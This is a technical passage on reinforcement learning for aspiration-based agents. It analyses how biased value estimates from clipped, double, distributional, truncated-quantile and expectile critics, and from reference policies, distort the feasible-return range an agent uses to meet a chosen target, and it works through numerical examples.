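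The correctly mirrored rule also fails in this example, because clipping moves each end inward by 33, which puts the lower endpoint above the upper one and leaves the agent with no usable range. Errors of at most 1, on returns between 50 and 100, are enough to cause this. Double Q-learning without clipping keeps a valid range of 64 to 86. Clipping both ends is therefore safe only where the true range is wide compared with the disagreement between critics multiplied by the number of steps over which it accumulates.

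A designer can soften the correction by using a general form that Nauman and colleagues describe, in which the value is the average of several critics minus β times their standard deviation:

mean − β · spread

For two critics, the standard deviation is half the difference between them, so β = 1 gives the smaller value and β = −1 the larger. The upper endpoint then needs a positive β and the lower endpoint a negative one. Using a magnitude of 0.2 instead of 1 moves each endpoint a fifth as far from the mean.

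The closest measurements for the flipped sign come from research on agents with cost limits, because these agents also try to lower an estimated quantity. Wu and colleagues replaced the cost estimate with the mean of several critics plus k times their spread. The critics differed only in their initial weights. On two simulated tasks with k = 2, the estimates rose from far below the true cost to at or above it, and the agent kept to its limit better. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses the same formula when learning from a fixed dataset.

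Both methods aim to keep the cost below a limit, so any overestimate is safe. An aspiration-based agent needs more precision, and Wu and colleagues warn that adjusting k alone can't precisely control the size of the correction, because the critics' disagreement is unstable. They stabilized training in other ways, which reduced the disagreement.

### The agent must act on the endpoints it trained on

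A narrower range does not make the agent miss its target if the backup and containment conditions hold. Whether they hold depends on how the agent computes the next state's endpoint when it rescales its target.

In a variant of the apple-shopping example, two critics estimate the return from buying two packs as 6.3 and 5.7. The true return is 6, and the value of one pack, 3, is known. With clipped training, the upper endpoint for walking to the market becomes 5.7, so its interval is 3 to 5.7. A robot's target of 4.35 is in the middle of this interval, so λ is ½. If the robot uses 5.7 again as the market's upper endpoint, its new target is 3 + ½ × 2.7 = 4.35. It then uses the critics' average of 6 to set the probability of buying two packs, which comes to 0.45, and brings home 4.35 apples on average.

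If the robot instead uses the unclipped value of 6 at the market, which is the true maximum, its new target is 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, and it overshoots by 0.15. Using the more accurate endpoint causes the miss because the action's interval was computed with the clipped one.

Let d be the average gap between the upper endpoint the agent uses while acting and the one in its training target. The upper endpoint's residual is then γd, which adds λγd to the miss at each step. With d = 1/3, λ = ½ and γ = 0.99, the overshoot can grow to about 16 in a task that never ends. If the code also takes the smaller critic at the lower end and the agent acts on the unclipped minimum, the lower residual has the same sign, and the agent overshoots whatever its target. If the code takes the larger critic there instead, the two residuals have opposite signs and together add (2λ − 1)γd per step, so the agent overshoots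 targets in the upper half of the range and falls short of those in the lower half.

A maximizer can ignore this mismatch, and common agents do. TD3 trains its actor on the first critic alone, although its training targets use the smaller of the two critics' estimates. Van Hasselt's agent and those of Nagarajan, White and Machado choose actions by the average of their two estimates. Averaging is sensible for ranking actions, but using the highest average as the state's upper endpoint would bring back the maximization bias. With ten equally good actions and uniform errors between −1 and 1, the highest average is too high by 0.62, even though the training target has no bias.

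An aspiration-based agent can avoid the mismatch with either method:

- With clipped critics, it uses the average of the two critics for each action's endpoint, and the smaller critic's value at the selected action as the state's upper endpoint.
- With double Q-learning, it again uses the average for each action. For the state, it takes B's value of the action that A prefers and A's value of the action that B prefers, and averages these two numbers.

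Both recipes reproduce the quantity toward which the average estimate trains, so the backup condition holds as far as the networks fit their targets. They also satisfy containment at the upper end, whatever the errors. In the clipped case, the smaller of two values can't exceed their average. In the double case, let x be A's preferred action and y be B's. Since B ranks y at least as high as x,

½ · [ Q̂_B(x) + Q̂_A(y) ] ≤ ½ · [ Q̂_B(y) + Q̂_A(y) ]

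and the right-hand side is the average estimate of an available action. The mirrored argument covers the lower end. The agent must still check that the two ends haven't crossed.

Double Q-learning removes one way that maximization bias makes an agent miss its target. In the earlier example of ten actions that all return 5, an agent with a single critic accepted a target of 5.6. With double Q-learning, both state endpoints average 5, so the agent enters the state with a rescaled target near 5. The individual action estimates still scatter around 5, but any mixture of the actions returns 5. The agent also needs to check the user's initial target against the state's endpoints, since the highest action estimate would still allow 5.6.

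The condition applies to every term in the training target. TD3 adds noise to the next action. Soft Actor-Critic, another widely used algorithm, adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, so the values it learns are returns plus bonuses. An agent that used these values as endpoints would plan with bonuses it never receives. The frozen copies in the training targets also lag behind the current networks, so even a careful implementation has some residual until learning settles.

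### Why double Q-learning can settle on the wrong maximum

Double Q-learning can also settle on an upper endpoint that is far too low. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, illustrate this with two states and γ = 0.99. In the first, the agent can stay and receive 1.1 per step, or leave and receive 1 per step from then on. Staying is worth 110 and leaving 100. They added independent errors between −1 and 1 to each estimate and solved for the values that the learning rule leaves unchanged on average. There are three solutions for the first state:

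| Value of the first state | Probability of choosing to stay |
|---|---|
| 100.16 | 62.2% |
| 101.16 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

The errors are much smaller than the difference of 10 between the two actions, but that difference appears in the learner's estimates only if they already reflect continued staying. When the estimated value is near 100, staying once looks barely better than leaving, so errors often reverse the choice, and the frequent wrong choices keep the estimate near 100. A maximizer that gets stuck there loses up to a tenth of its return.

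An aspiration-based agent loses less. Ren and colleagues prove that every such solution equals the true value of some policy that sometimes chooses at random, if the two estimates' errors are independent. An agent whose upper endpoint is 101.16 therefore has a consistent bound. It refuses targets between 101.16 and 110 but can hit lower ones. The same applies in the never-ending task above, where double Q-learning's upper endpoint of 86 is the value of a policy that picks the better action 72 percent of the time.

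Clipping removes this property. Ren and colleagues show that clipped double Q-learning can also have several solutions, but these need not be the value of any policy. If a state has only one action, every policy has the same value there, yet the smaller of two noisy estimates is still below that value on average. Because its bounds may not be returns that any policy would produce, an agent with clipped critics depends on the matching rule to avoid a miss.

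The solutions may also be unstable. Ren and colleagues compare them to saddle points, where an optimizer can stay for a long time before moving on. If the upper endpoint rises from 101 toward 110 during training, the estimates for earlier states will lag behind it, and an agent acting in the meantime will overshoot. For maximizers, Ren and colleagues put a floor under the training target, computed by planning on a simplified version of the problem. This improved results on Atari games.

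### Methods that tune the bias

Ordinary Q-learning overestimates the maximum and double Q-learning underestimates it, so several recent methods aim for a bias in between. In Li and colleagues' method, one estimate proposes its K best actions, and the other chooses the best of these and supplies its value. With K = 1, this is double Q-learning. When K equals the number of actions, the second estimate both chooses and evaluates the action, so the bias is positive again. In the Atari game Asterix, the method's average return was at least 53 percent higher than that of the best alternatives the group tested. For the lower endpoint, the first estimate would propose its K worst actions.

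Their bandit experiment also shows that the theory of double estimation doesn't fully apply to learning. All arms had the same average reward, so the double estimate should have been unbiased. But Double Q-learning's highest value was below zero, and further below with 80 arms than with 20. This may be because the learner chose its own data. An arm with an unlucky start gets fewer trials, so its low estimate lasts longer.

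*Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) replaces the smaller of two critics' values with a weighted average of both. A weight of w on the larger value corresponds to β = 1 − 2w in the general formula, so w = ½ gives the plain average. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* instead mixes the clipped value of one actor's action with an estimate based on another actor's action.

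All of these methods need a signal for choosing the right setting. A maximizer can use its score, and Nauman and colleagues describe a method that adjusts β during training to raise the agent's reward. That signal can mislead an aspiration-based agent, because the most rewarding setting may be a biased one. Another method in their comparison adjusts β to reduce the critics' estimated error, which suits an endpoint of the range better. Gao and colleagues do something similar for costs. They add an artificial cost in states that resemble earlier unsafe ones, then raise or lower it by comparing the estimated cost with the discounted cost of sampled episodes.

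A general improvement to the network may help more than any of these corrections. Nauman and colleagues found that layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose. Clipping often lowered the scores of agents that already used general techniques like this. Layer normalization isn't designed to push estimates up or down, so a designer could apply it unchanged to both endpoints. However, it did little for agents' scores in one of the two groups of tasks, and its effect on a learned minimum is unknown.

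### Sat-EnQ: a satisficing target for a maximizing agent

One recent method limits overestimation by telling the learner that a certain value is good enough. Çiftçi (2025), in *Sat-EnQ*, caps the value of the next state in the training target:

r + γ · min{ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′), B(s′) + m }

B(s′) is a running estimate of the returns the agent has obtained from s′, and m is a margin, set to 0.5. Four small networks learn with this target, and a larger network then learns to reproduce their average. The larger network is then trained further with ordinary Double DQN, without the cap, so the finished agent maximizes.

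On CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, Sat-EnQ averaged 354 points over ten runs and DQN averaged 249. Half of the DQN runs but none of the Sat-EnQ runs ended below 50 percent of the best possible score. On Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm and reward is rare, every Sat-EnQ run got the lowest possible score, −500, while DQN averaged −80. Çiftçi attributes the Acrobot result to the cautious updates, which heFsays kept the agent from exploring enough to find the reward.

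The training loss also contains a smaller term that, according to the text, keeps values from exceeding the threshold B + m. But the printed formula penalizes values below the threshold, which pushes them up toward it. The results therefore don't clearly show the effect of the cap alone.

Sat-EnQ has no lower endpoint and never aims for a chosen return, so it does not test an aspiration-based agent. Its cap could in principle limit the upper endpoint, and a matching floor of B(s′) − m could limit the lower one. But with a margin of 0.5, the range after any action would be at most about 1 wide, centered on the return the agent already gets. On CartPole, where scores run to several hundred, such an agent would have to refuse nearly every target its user might set.

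## Can a distributional critic supply the range?

Distributional critics can supply the range if the agent trains one for a maximizing policy and one for a minimizing policy, and uses the mean of each as an endpoint. A single critic is not enough because it learns how one policy's return varies by chance, and the agent cannot choose which of those returns it gets. The means also have the same biases as ordinary value estimates, although the rest of the distribution offers some new ways to correct them.

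### Three ranges that are easy to confuse

A distributional critic outputs low and high values for each action, which look like a ready-made interval. But three different ranges can surround an action's value:

- The spread of one policy's return runs from its unluckiest outcome to its luckiest. A distributional critic learns this.
- The feasible-return interval runs from the lowest to the highest expected return that any policy can achieve. An aspiration-based agent needs this.
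- The uncertainty of an estimate is the distance by which it might differ from the true value. More data reduces it.

Two one-step decisions show that the spread cannot stand in for the feasible-return interval:

| Decision | Spread of the greedy policy's return | Feasible-return interval | Target of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, which pays 0 or 10 by coin flip | 0 to 10 | exactly 5 | Impossible |
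| Free choice between a sure 0 and a sure 10 | exactly 10 | 0 to 10 | Possible |

If an agent takes the spread as its range, it accepts the target of 8 in the coin-flip state but receives 5 on average, a shortfall of 3. The miss formula gives the same shortfall. With an expected reward of 5, the residuals are 5 at the lower end and −5 at the upper end, so with λ = 0.8 the miss is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3. In the other state, the greedy policy always receives 10, so the agent rejects the target of 8, although it could have met that target on average by taking the sure 10 four times out of five.

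Uncertainty differs from both the spread and the feasible-return interval. After n coin flips, the standard error of the agent's average is 5/√n, which is 2.5 after four flips and 0.5 after a hundred. However often the agent flips the coin, the spread is still 0 to 10 and the feasible-return interval is still a single point. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), who brought distributional critics into deep reinforcement learning, stress in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that the distribution describes the randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment.

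### How a categorical critic works

Bellemare and colleagues use a categorical critic, which represents the return as a histogram. The designer fixes a lowest value V_min, a highest value V_max and the number of evenly spaced values, called atoms, that span this range. For each action, the network outputs a probability for every atom. The best-known version, C51, has 51 atoms from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart.

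To learn from a transition with reward r, the critic takes the distribution of the selected next action and moves each atom z to r + γz. The result usually falls between two atoms, so the critic divides the probability between them, giving more to the closer one. For example, with r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the atom at 4 moves to 4.96, so 60 percent of its probability goes to the atom at 4.8 and 40 percent to the atom at 5.2. The network then trains to predict the resulting histogram, much as a classifier trains to predict labels.

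This division preserves the mean, since 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 5.2 = 4.96, but it adds spread that the environment does not contain. Each division adds a variance of at most a quarter of the squared spacing, or 0.04 for C51. Over a long task with γ = 0.99, the added variance can reach about 2, so a deterministic return can appear to have a standard deviation of 1.4. Bellemare and colleagues found that their critic learned wide, often bell-shaped distributions in Atari games that are deterministic, and they suspected that this was the cause.

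The fixed support, the interval from V_min to V_max, causes a more serious error. If r + γz lies beyond V_max, the critic moves it back to V_max, so no estimate can exceed that value. In the never-ending task that pays 0.5 or 1 per step, the true range is 50 to 100, but with C51's support both estimated ends settle at 10. The agent accepts a target of 10 and overshoots it by 40 to 90, depending on which actions it happens to take.

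Clipping returns at V_max may not hurt a maximizer, because returns above V_max then count as equally good. Bellemare and colleagues chose C51's support from preliminary experiments on five games, so they tuned it for high scores. An aspiration-based agent needs a support that contains every possible return, which the convergence theorem in *ADDQ* also requires. For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the support has to run from −100 to 100, ten times the width of C51's.

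*Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the preset support as a fundamental limitation of such critics and introduces DySEL, an algorithm that learns the support during training. DySEL has to keep the support narrow enough for the training loss to remain a tight bound on the squared Bellman error, but wide enough to cover the distribution that represents each training target. A learned support would remove the cap, but it would still only be the range of values the network can express, not the feasible-return interval.

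### How a quantile critic works

For each action, a quantile critic learns M values at evenly spaced quantiles of the return, each with a fixed probability of 1/M. With M = 25, the lowest value is the 2 percent quantile and the highest is the 98 percent quantile.

To learn the quantile at fraction u, the critic raises its estimate by a step proportional to u when a sampled target lies above it, and lowers it by a step proportional to 1 − u when the target lies below. At u = 0.9, upward steps are nine times as large as downward ones, so they balance when nine samples in ten lie below the estimate.

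A quantile critic has no fixed support, so its estimates have no cap, but it can miss rare outcomes. If an action returns 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, its expected return is 1. A critic with 25 quantiles, the highest at 98 percent, would estimate a mean of 0 even if perfectly trained, because all of its quantiles would be 0.

Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no set of M equally likely values can represent an event much rarer than 1/M, whatever the training method. They also tested critics on a chain of decisions in which a risky first action led to a catastrophe two steps later with probability 0.005. Critics with 128 values misjudged this probability by a factor of more than 100. Such critics needed about 10/p values to locate a catastrophe of probability p, or 2,000 here. If the catastrophe lowers the return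 by 1,000, overlooking it makes an endpoint of the range 5 too high.

### One critic for each end

The agent can train one critic, Z+, for the maximizing policy and another, Z−, for the minimizing policy:

upper: r + γ · Z+(s′, a*), where a* is the action whose distribution Z+(s′, ·) has the highest mean

lower: r + γ · Z−(s′, b*), where b* is the action whose distribution Z−(s′, ·) has the lowest mean

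The upper endpoint Q̂+(s, a) is then the mean of Z+(s, a), and the lower endpoint Q̂−(s, a) is the mean of Z−(s, a). For a categorical critic, each mean is the sum of the atoms weighted by their probabilities, and for a quantile critic it is the plain average of the M values. Maximizing agents also use the mean of a distributional critic. For example, *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains the critic on the whole distribution but the policy on its mean.

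The lower critic must also select its action by the mean rather than the worst outcome. Suppose the agent can choose between the coin flip and a sure payment of 1. The lowest expected return is 1. A critic that selected by the worst outcome would choose the coin flip, because it can pay 0, and would set the lower endpoint at 5, the coin flip's mean.

Using only the means also avoids an instability that Bellemare and colleagues found. They proved that when the learner always selects the action with the highest estimated mean, the mean converges quickly to the best possible value, but the distribution need not converge. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so the learner can switch between them forever. The learned mean stays at 0, while the learned range alternates between the single point 0 and the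 interval from −1 to 1.

Learning a distribution does not remove maximization bias, because the learner still selects the action with the highest estimated mean. According to *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), the overestimation appears across entire regions of the learned distribution, not only in its mean. That algorithm corrects it by training two critics toward the whole distribution of whichever critic has the lower mean. To estimate the lower endpoint of the range, the agent would have to use the distribution with the higher mean instead, as with ordinary clipped critics.

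Distributional critics nevertheless help maximizers. On 57 Atari games, C51 reached a median score of 178 percent of the human level, compared with 79 percent for DQN, even though both agents chose the action with the highest estimated mean return. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that a distribution gives the network a more stable training target. A more stable target could also make a learned endpoint more reliable, but a higher score is no evidence that the mean is accurate.

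### How accurate are the means and the tails?

Haußmann and Kandemir measured the accuracy directly in 2026. They trained agents on four simulated robots for a million steps, froze each policy, and compared the critics' predictions with the returns the policy received. One critic was an implicit quantile network (IQN), which can estimate the value at any quantile fraction. They compared it with the ordinary critic of Soft Actor-Critic, which estimates only the mean.

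| Robot | IQN's spread relative to the actual spread | Returns inside IQN's 80% interval | Error of IQN's mean | Error of the ordinary critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 times | 5% | −74 | −55 |
| Walker2d | 4.9 times | 46% | −44 | −14 |
| Hopper | 11.2 times | 24% | +2 | +2 |
| Ant | 1.2 times | 27% | −37 | −14 |

The quantile critic's mean was less accurate than the ordinary critic's on three robots and no more accurate on the others. Haußmann and Kandemir attribute the errors to the training targets, which use the smaller of two critics' estimates. An aspiration-based agent that took IQN's mean on HalfCheetah as its upper endpoint and aimed for it would follow the maximizing policy and overshoot by 74.

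The small error on Hopper is misleading. The interval was eleven times too wide, yet it contained only 24 percent of returns. After the two means were aligned, it contained all of them, so the means in individual runs must have been far off in different directions.

The tails were therefore also unreliable. Haußmann and Kandemir's own critic, which learns a smooth density instead of a fixed number of values, matched the shape of the returns best on three of the four robots. But its mean was less accurate than IQN's on three of them, so matching the shape better does not guarantee a more accurate endpoint.

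These critics learned while their policies were still changing. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes the policy before training the critic, which is closer to learning the value of a fixed reference policy. It compares C51, IQN and two newer critics, one of them based on flow matching, a technique from generative modeling. The paper's own flow-based critic was competitive with the older designs but did not make them obsolete. Its average distance from the actual return distributions ranged from 16.9 to 20.0 across training runs. The error in a predicted mean can be no larger than this distance, but the distance also includes errors in the distribution's shape.

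### Dropping the highest quantiles

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, use the distribution to correct its own mean. Their method, truncated quantile critics (TQC), works as follows:

1. Five critics each predict 25 quantiles for the next state and action.
2. The learner pools the 125 values and sorts them.
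3. It drops the highest ones, typically 10 of the 125.
4. It multiplies the remaining values by γ, adds the reward, and trains all five critics toward the result.

Choosing how many values to drop gives finer control over the correction than taking the smallest of several critics. The correction also grows with the spread of the pool, so it is larger for actions with highly variable returns, where overestimation tends to be worst. For the lower endpoint, a designer would reverse the third step and drop the lowest values, because minimization makes those too low. No one appears to have published a test of this reversed version.

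Kuznetsov and colleagues measured the bias in a problem with a single state and a continuous range of actions, where they could calculate the true values. They trained the critics on 50 noisy rewards and repeated the experiment 100 times. With a suitable number of dropped values, TQC had a smaller bias and a lower variance than any ensemble that averaged its critics or took their minimum.

The best number of values to drop per critic depends on the task. Among five simulated robots, scores were highest with five dropped for Hopper, none for HalfCheetah, and two for the other three. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites this sensitivity as a reason to set the number automatically. The number that gives the highest score may not make the mean correct.

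Another problem is that the pool mixes two of the three ranges. Its values differ partly because the critics disagree, which is a sign of error, and partly because returns vary by chance, even when the critics are accurate. Suppose a state offers only the coin flip, and the critics have learned it perfectly. Half the pool is 0 and half is 10. Dropping the highest 8 percent lowers the mean from 5 to 4.57, and dropping the lowest 8 percent raises it to 5.43. The upper endpoint is then below the lower one, although the state offers no choice of action and so there is no bias to correct.

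TQC also needs the matching rule for clipped critics. Its critics train on the truncated mean of the next state, so the agent must use that truncated mean as the state's endpoint when it rescales its target. For the endpoints of individual actions, the agent must use the full mean of all five critics, because the critics' training targets already include the truncation.

Kuznetsov and colleagues also recorded which critics had produced the dropped values. In a typical state, one critic accounted for 35 percent of them and another for 9 percent, but across all states the five shares were nearly equal. The critics overestimated in different states, so subtracting a single constant from each critic would not correct the error.

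### Using the spread to decide how much to correct

ADDQ uses the distribution to choose between two learning rules. Ordinary Q-learning overestimates most where returns are noisy, while double Q-learning can underestimate, so ADDQ relies more on double Q-learning where the learned distribution is wide. It trains two distributional critics, A and B. When it updates A, it selects the next action a* by A's mean and trains toward a mixture of the two critics' distributions:

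r + γZ, where Z follows A's distribution for a* with probability β and B's with probability 1 − β

This is ordinary Q-learning when β = 1 and double Q-learning when β = 0. To set β, the learner divides the variance of an action's learned return by the average variance over all actions in the state. β is 0.75 if this ratio is below 0.75, 0.25 if it is above 1.25, and 0.5 otherwise.

In a small grid world with a noisy region and a false goal, this rule had a much smaller bias than Q-learning or double Q-learning. On ten Atari games with ten runs each, ADDQ scored higher than both and never failed completely on a game. On simulated robots, it did better than single and double critics but much worse than clipped ones.

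The same rule would work at the lower endpoint if the learner selected the action with the lowest mean. Double estimation counters both biases, so β keeps the same sign, whereas the truncation in TQC would have to be reversed.

But the comparison between actions is designed for a maximizer, whose choices don't change if all its estimates are too high by the same amount. Suppose ten equally good actions have equally noisy estimates, with errors uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Every variance ratio is 1, so β is 0.5 and the upper endpoint is still too high by 0.41 on average, half the bias of Q-learning. An aspiration-based agent would accept targets it can't reach, so it would need a rule based on the absolute size of the variance.

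### Expectiles over actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) instead replaces the maximum with a softer statistic, the expectile, which generalizes the mean as quantiles generalize the median. The expectile at level ω is the number m that minimizes the average squared error when values above m have weight ω and values below it have weight 1 − ω. At ω = 0.5, the expectile is the mean. It approaches the maximum as ω approaches 1 and the minimum as ω approaches 0.

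Implicit Q-learning learns from a fixed dataset and separates the agent's choices from chance by training two networks:

- V̂(s) learns the expectile of Q̂(s, a) over the actions that the dataset contains for that state.
- Q̂(s, a) learns the ordinary mean of r + γV̂(s′) over the outcomes of the action.

For an aspiration-based agent, a pair of networks with a high ω would provide the upper endpoint, and a second pair with 1 − ω would provide the lower one. If the dataset contains the action with a sure return of 0 and the action with a sure return of 10 equally often, ω = 0.9 gives a range of 1 to 9. In the coin-flip state, the only action has a mean return of 5, so both endpoints are correctly 5.

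These endpoints satisfy both consistency conditions if the networks fit their targets exactly. Q̂ is by definition the one-step backup of V̂, and an expectile always lies between the lowest and highest action value. A specific policy also achieves each endpoint. Setting the derivative of the lopsided error to zero gives

V̂(s) = Σ w(a) · Q̂(s, a)

where w(a) is proportional to the action's frequency in the data, multiplied by ω if its value lies above V̂(s) and by 1 − ω if it lies below. A policy that plays each action with probability w(a) therefore has exactly the value V̂. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that V̂ never decreases as ω rises, so exact endpoints can't cross. They also proved that V̂ never exceeds the best value achievable with the actions in the data, and approaches it as ω approaches 1.

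The learned range is narrower than the true one. In the never-ending task with rewards of 0.5 and 1, ω = 0.9 gives a range of 55 to 95 instead of 50 to 100 if both actions are equally common. The range shrinks much more when a good action is rare. If the action with a guaranteed return of 10 makes up only 1 percent of the data, the upper endpoint is 0.83, and the agent would refuse a target of 5 even though it could meet that target.

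Raising ω widens the range but makes training harder, and Kostrikov and colleagues used values of 0.7 and 0.9 for most tasks. Expectiles don't fully remove maximization bias. With many equally good actions and errors uniform between −1 and 1, the expectile at ω = 0.9 is too high by about 0.5, while the maximum of ten such estimates is too high by 0.82 on average. Kostrikov and colleagues added clipped double critics for this reason, and the lower endpoint would need the mirrored version. The agent must also choose only actions in the data, because the networks never learn the values of other actions.

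Experiments with implicit Q-learning show that the upper endpoint can still exceed the returns in the data. In one maze, the dataset held one ideal path and 99 random ones, and the values learned with ω = 0.95 closely matched the true optimum. In six harder mazes, a simulated four-legged robot had to combine parts of different recorded paths. Implicit Q-learning scored 378 points in total, compared with 304 for the best competing method and 125 for a method that only evaluated the policy that produced the data.

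### Expectiles over luck

Kostrikov and colleagues first considered a simpler method, in which a single network learns the expectile of r + γQ̂(s′, a′) directly. They rejected it because a high target may come from a lucky transition rather than a good action. In the coin-flip state, this method with ω = 0.9 gives a range of 1 to 9. The agent accepts a target of 8, receives 5, and falls short by 3, as if it had used the spread of the return.

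In *Endpoint Replay*, Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) take this kind of expectile over the rewards of several consecutive steps plus the estimated value of the state that follows, so that a maximizer can learn from a much smaller memory of past transitions. They proved that the method converges to the best policy in environments without randomness, where all differences between returns come from the agent's choices. With randomness, a high-variance reward can raise an action's estimated value without raising its average return, and they advise against using the method in highly random environments.

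Their values also depend on the number of steps. For ω of at least 0.5, an expectile over 20 steps is never higher than one over 10, because good and bad luck partly cancel over more steps. An upper endpoint learned this way would therefore change with the number of steps, which has no effect on what the agent can achieve.

Panahi and colleagues suggest gradually lowering ω to 0.5 during training, so that the expectile becomes an ordinary mean and the bias from luck disappears. This would not help an aspiration-based agent, because at ω = 0.5 the upper and lower endpoints both equal the value of the policy that collected the data.

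## Can the target be met with bounds that are checked but not extreme?

The target can be met with such bounds if it lies between the values of two fixed policies. The agent can use these values in place of the true minimum and maximum, and if they are exact, it still meets its target on average. A network can learn them without maximization bias, and a designer can check them by running the two policies and averaging their returns. However, the agent has to refuse some achievable targets.

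### Reference policies

Dima and colleagues developed this idea for agents with several metrics, whose many-sided sets of achievable totals take a lot of computation to find. For d metrics, they replace each set with the shape whose corners are the values of d + 1 reference policies, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three.

With one metric, the shape is the interval between the values of two policies, a low policy with values V_lo and Q_lo and a high policy with values V_hi and Q_hi. The agent runs the usual algorithm with these four functions as its endpoints. They satisfy the backup condition from the analysis of the miss. They also satisfy the containment condition, because a fixed policy's value in a state is an average of its action values.

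In the apple-shopping example, the low policy might take the bus and buy one pack, for an average of 2 apples. The high policy might walk and buy a second pack half the time, for an average of 4.5. The robot then accepts targets from 2 to 4.5 and refuses 1 and 5, although both are feasible. Its target at the market always lies between 3 and 4.5, so it never buys the second pack more than half the time. If the endpoints were the true extremes, a target of 6 would make it buy two packs on every trip.

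Dima and colleagues use the minimizing and maximizing policies when there is only one metric, but their proof does not require those policies. Dumas's last algorithm, LRAR-DQN, is a learned version with more moderate policies.

Reference policies limit the targets the agent carries through the episode, but not its actions. A robot with a target of 2.5 may still mix staying at home with walking, although neither reference policy ever stays at home. A designer can prevent this by letting the agent choose only among actions that at least one reference policy sometimes takes. V_hi(s) is an average over the high policy's actions, so at least one of them is worth V_hi(s) or more. Likewise, at least one of the low policy's actions is worth V_lo(s) or less. The agent can therefore still bracket its target, and the guarantee holds.

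The order of the two values can also reverse, because a policy that earns more from the start may earn less from some later state. Suppose the low policy is worth 6 in such a state and the high policy is worth 2. An agent with λ = ¼ then sets its target to 6 + ¼ × (2 − 6) = 5. The proof does not depend on which value is larger, so the agent still meets its target as long as it clips action targets to the range between the two values, in either order.

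To find reference policies, Dima and colleagues start from a feasible point inside the target set and build policies backwards from the end of the episode. They score each action by how well its value lines up with a chosen direction from that point, and they add policies until the policies' values surround the point. With one metric, the score is +1 for every action on the desired side of the point and −1 for every action on the other side, so a moderate action scores as well as an extreme one. In simulated environments with ten time steps, the search needed on average fewer than 2d + 1 policies for d metrics, or fewer than three for one metric.

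### Learning the value of a fixed policy

A network can learn the value of a fixed policy with expected SARSA, whose training target uses an average of the next state's estimates, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. If the errors in those estimates are zero on average, so is the error in the weighted average. When ten actions are equally good, the highest of their estimates is biased upward, but the estimate for a policy that picks among them at random is not, so no bias builds up over the steps of an episode.

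This works only if the designer's choice of policy doesn't depend on the noise in its evaluation. Suppose a designer trains twenty equally good policies, estimates each one's value with an error between −1 and 1, and keeps the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is too high by 0.9 on average. Evaluating the chosen policy again on new data removes the bias.

Other errors remain, as an experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues shows. They estimated the values of expert policies for five simulated robots with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly trains a network toward the one-step backup of an earlier copy of itself. The average error was at most 11 percent of the average true value when the data came from the expert policy, but between 10 and 30 percent when they came from a noisy version that acted at random half the time. The training target uses the network's estimate of the value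 of the expert's next action, and the noisy data seldom contain that action.

Fitted Q-evaluation can also diverge. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that this often happened in their preliminary tests on policies trained with a conservative offline method.

An aspiration-based agent makes missing data more likely because it combines actions from the low and high policies. After taking one action from each, it may reach a state that neither policy would visit on its own. Dumas suspected this kind of problem in the empty room, and his proposed remedy, further training on the states the combined agent visits, also applies here.

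### Checking the range by running the policies

A designer can check the range without trusting the networks' estimates. Suppose a network estimates the maximum return from the start state at 114, while the true maximum is 100. If the designer runs the network's policy and averages the returns, the average can't exceed 100, except through sampling error, because no policy exceeds the true maximum. Likewise, the average for the learned minimizing policy can't fall below the true minimum, except through sampling error. Poor learning therefore narrows the interval between the two averages but, apart from sampling error, doesn't move it outside the feasible-return interval.

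Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of episodes that this takes. If every return lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of n independent episodes is off by ε or more is at most

2 · exp( −2nε² )

To keep this probability at δ or below, the designer needs

n ≥ ln( 2/δ ) / ( 2ε² )

If returns range from 0 to 1, estimating each endpoint to within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence takes 738 episodes, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,445. If returns range from 0 to 100, the same numbers of episodes give errors of 5 and 1.

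The designer can make the interval safer by adding ε to the lower average and subtracting ε from the upper one. Only one direction of error then matters at each end, so 738 episodes per policy are enough for 95 percent confidence that both adjusted endpoints lie inside the true range. If both averages have to be within 0.05 of the truth in either direction, the same confidence takes 877 episodes per policy.

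Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the returns, so it often overestimates how many episodes are needed. If the returns have a standard deviation of only 0.1, about 385 episodes are enough for an error of 0.01.

Rollouts from the start state don't test the endpoints in later states. Checking each later state takes as many episodes again and requires a simulator that can start there. A rescaling agent uses endpoints in every state it visits, so most of the endpoints it uses remain unchecked.

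Running an extreme policy can also be what the designer wants to avoid. It does no harm in a simulator, but outside one only moderate reference policies are safe to run.

If a designer has only recorded data, one option is to reweight whole episodes by how much more likely the policy in question would have been to produce them. The variance of this estimate grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, reweight single transitions instead. For a value function q and a weight function w, they compute

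L(w, q) = q(s₀, π) + E[ w(s, a) · ( r + γq(s′, π) − q(s, a) ) ]

where s₀ is the start state, q(s, π) is the value of the policy's own action in s, and the expectation is over the recorded data. This is the estimated value at the start plus a weighted average of the residuals. If the weights are right, L equals the policy's true value for any q. If q is right, L equals the true value for any weights.

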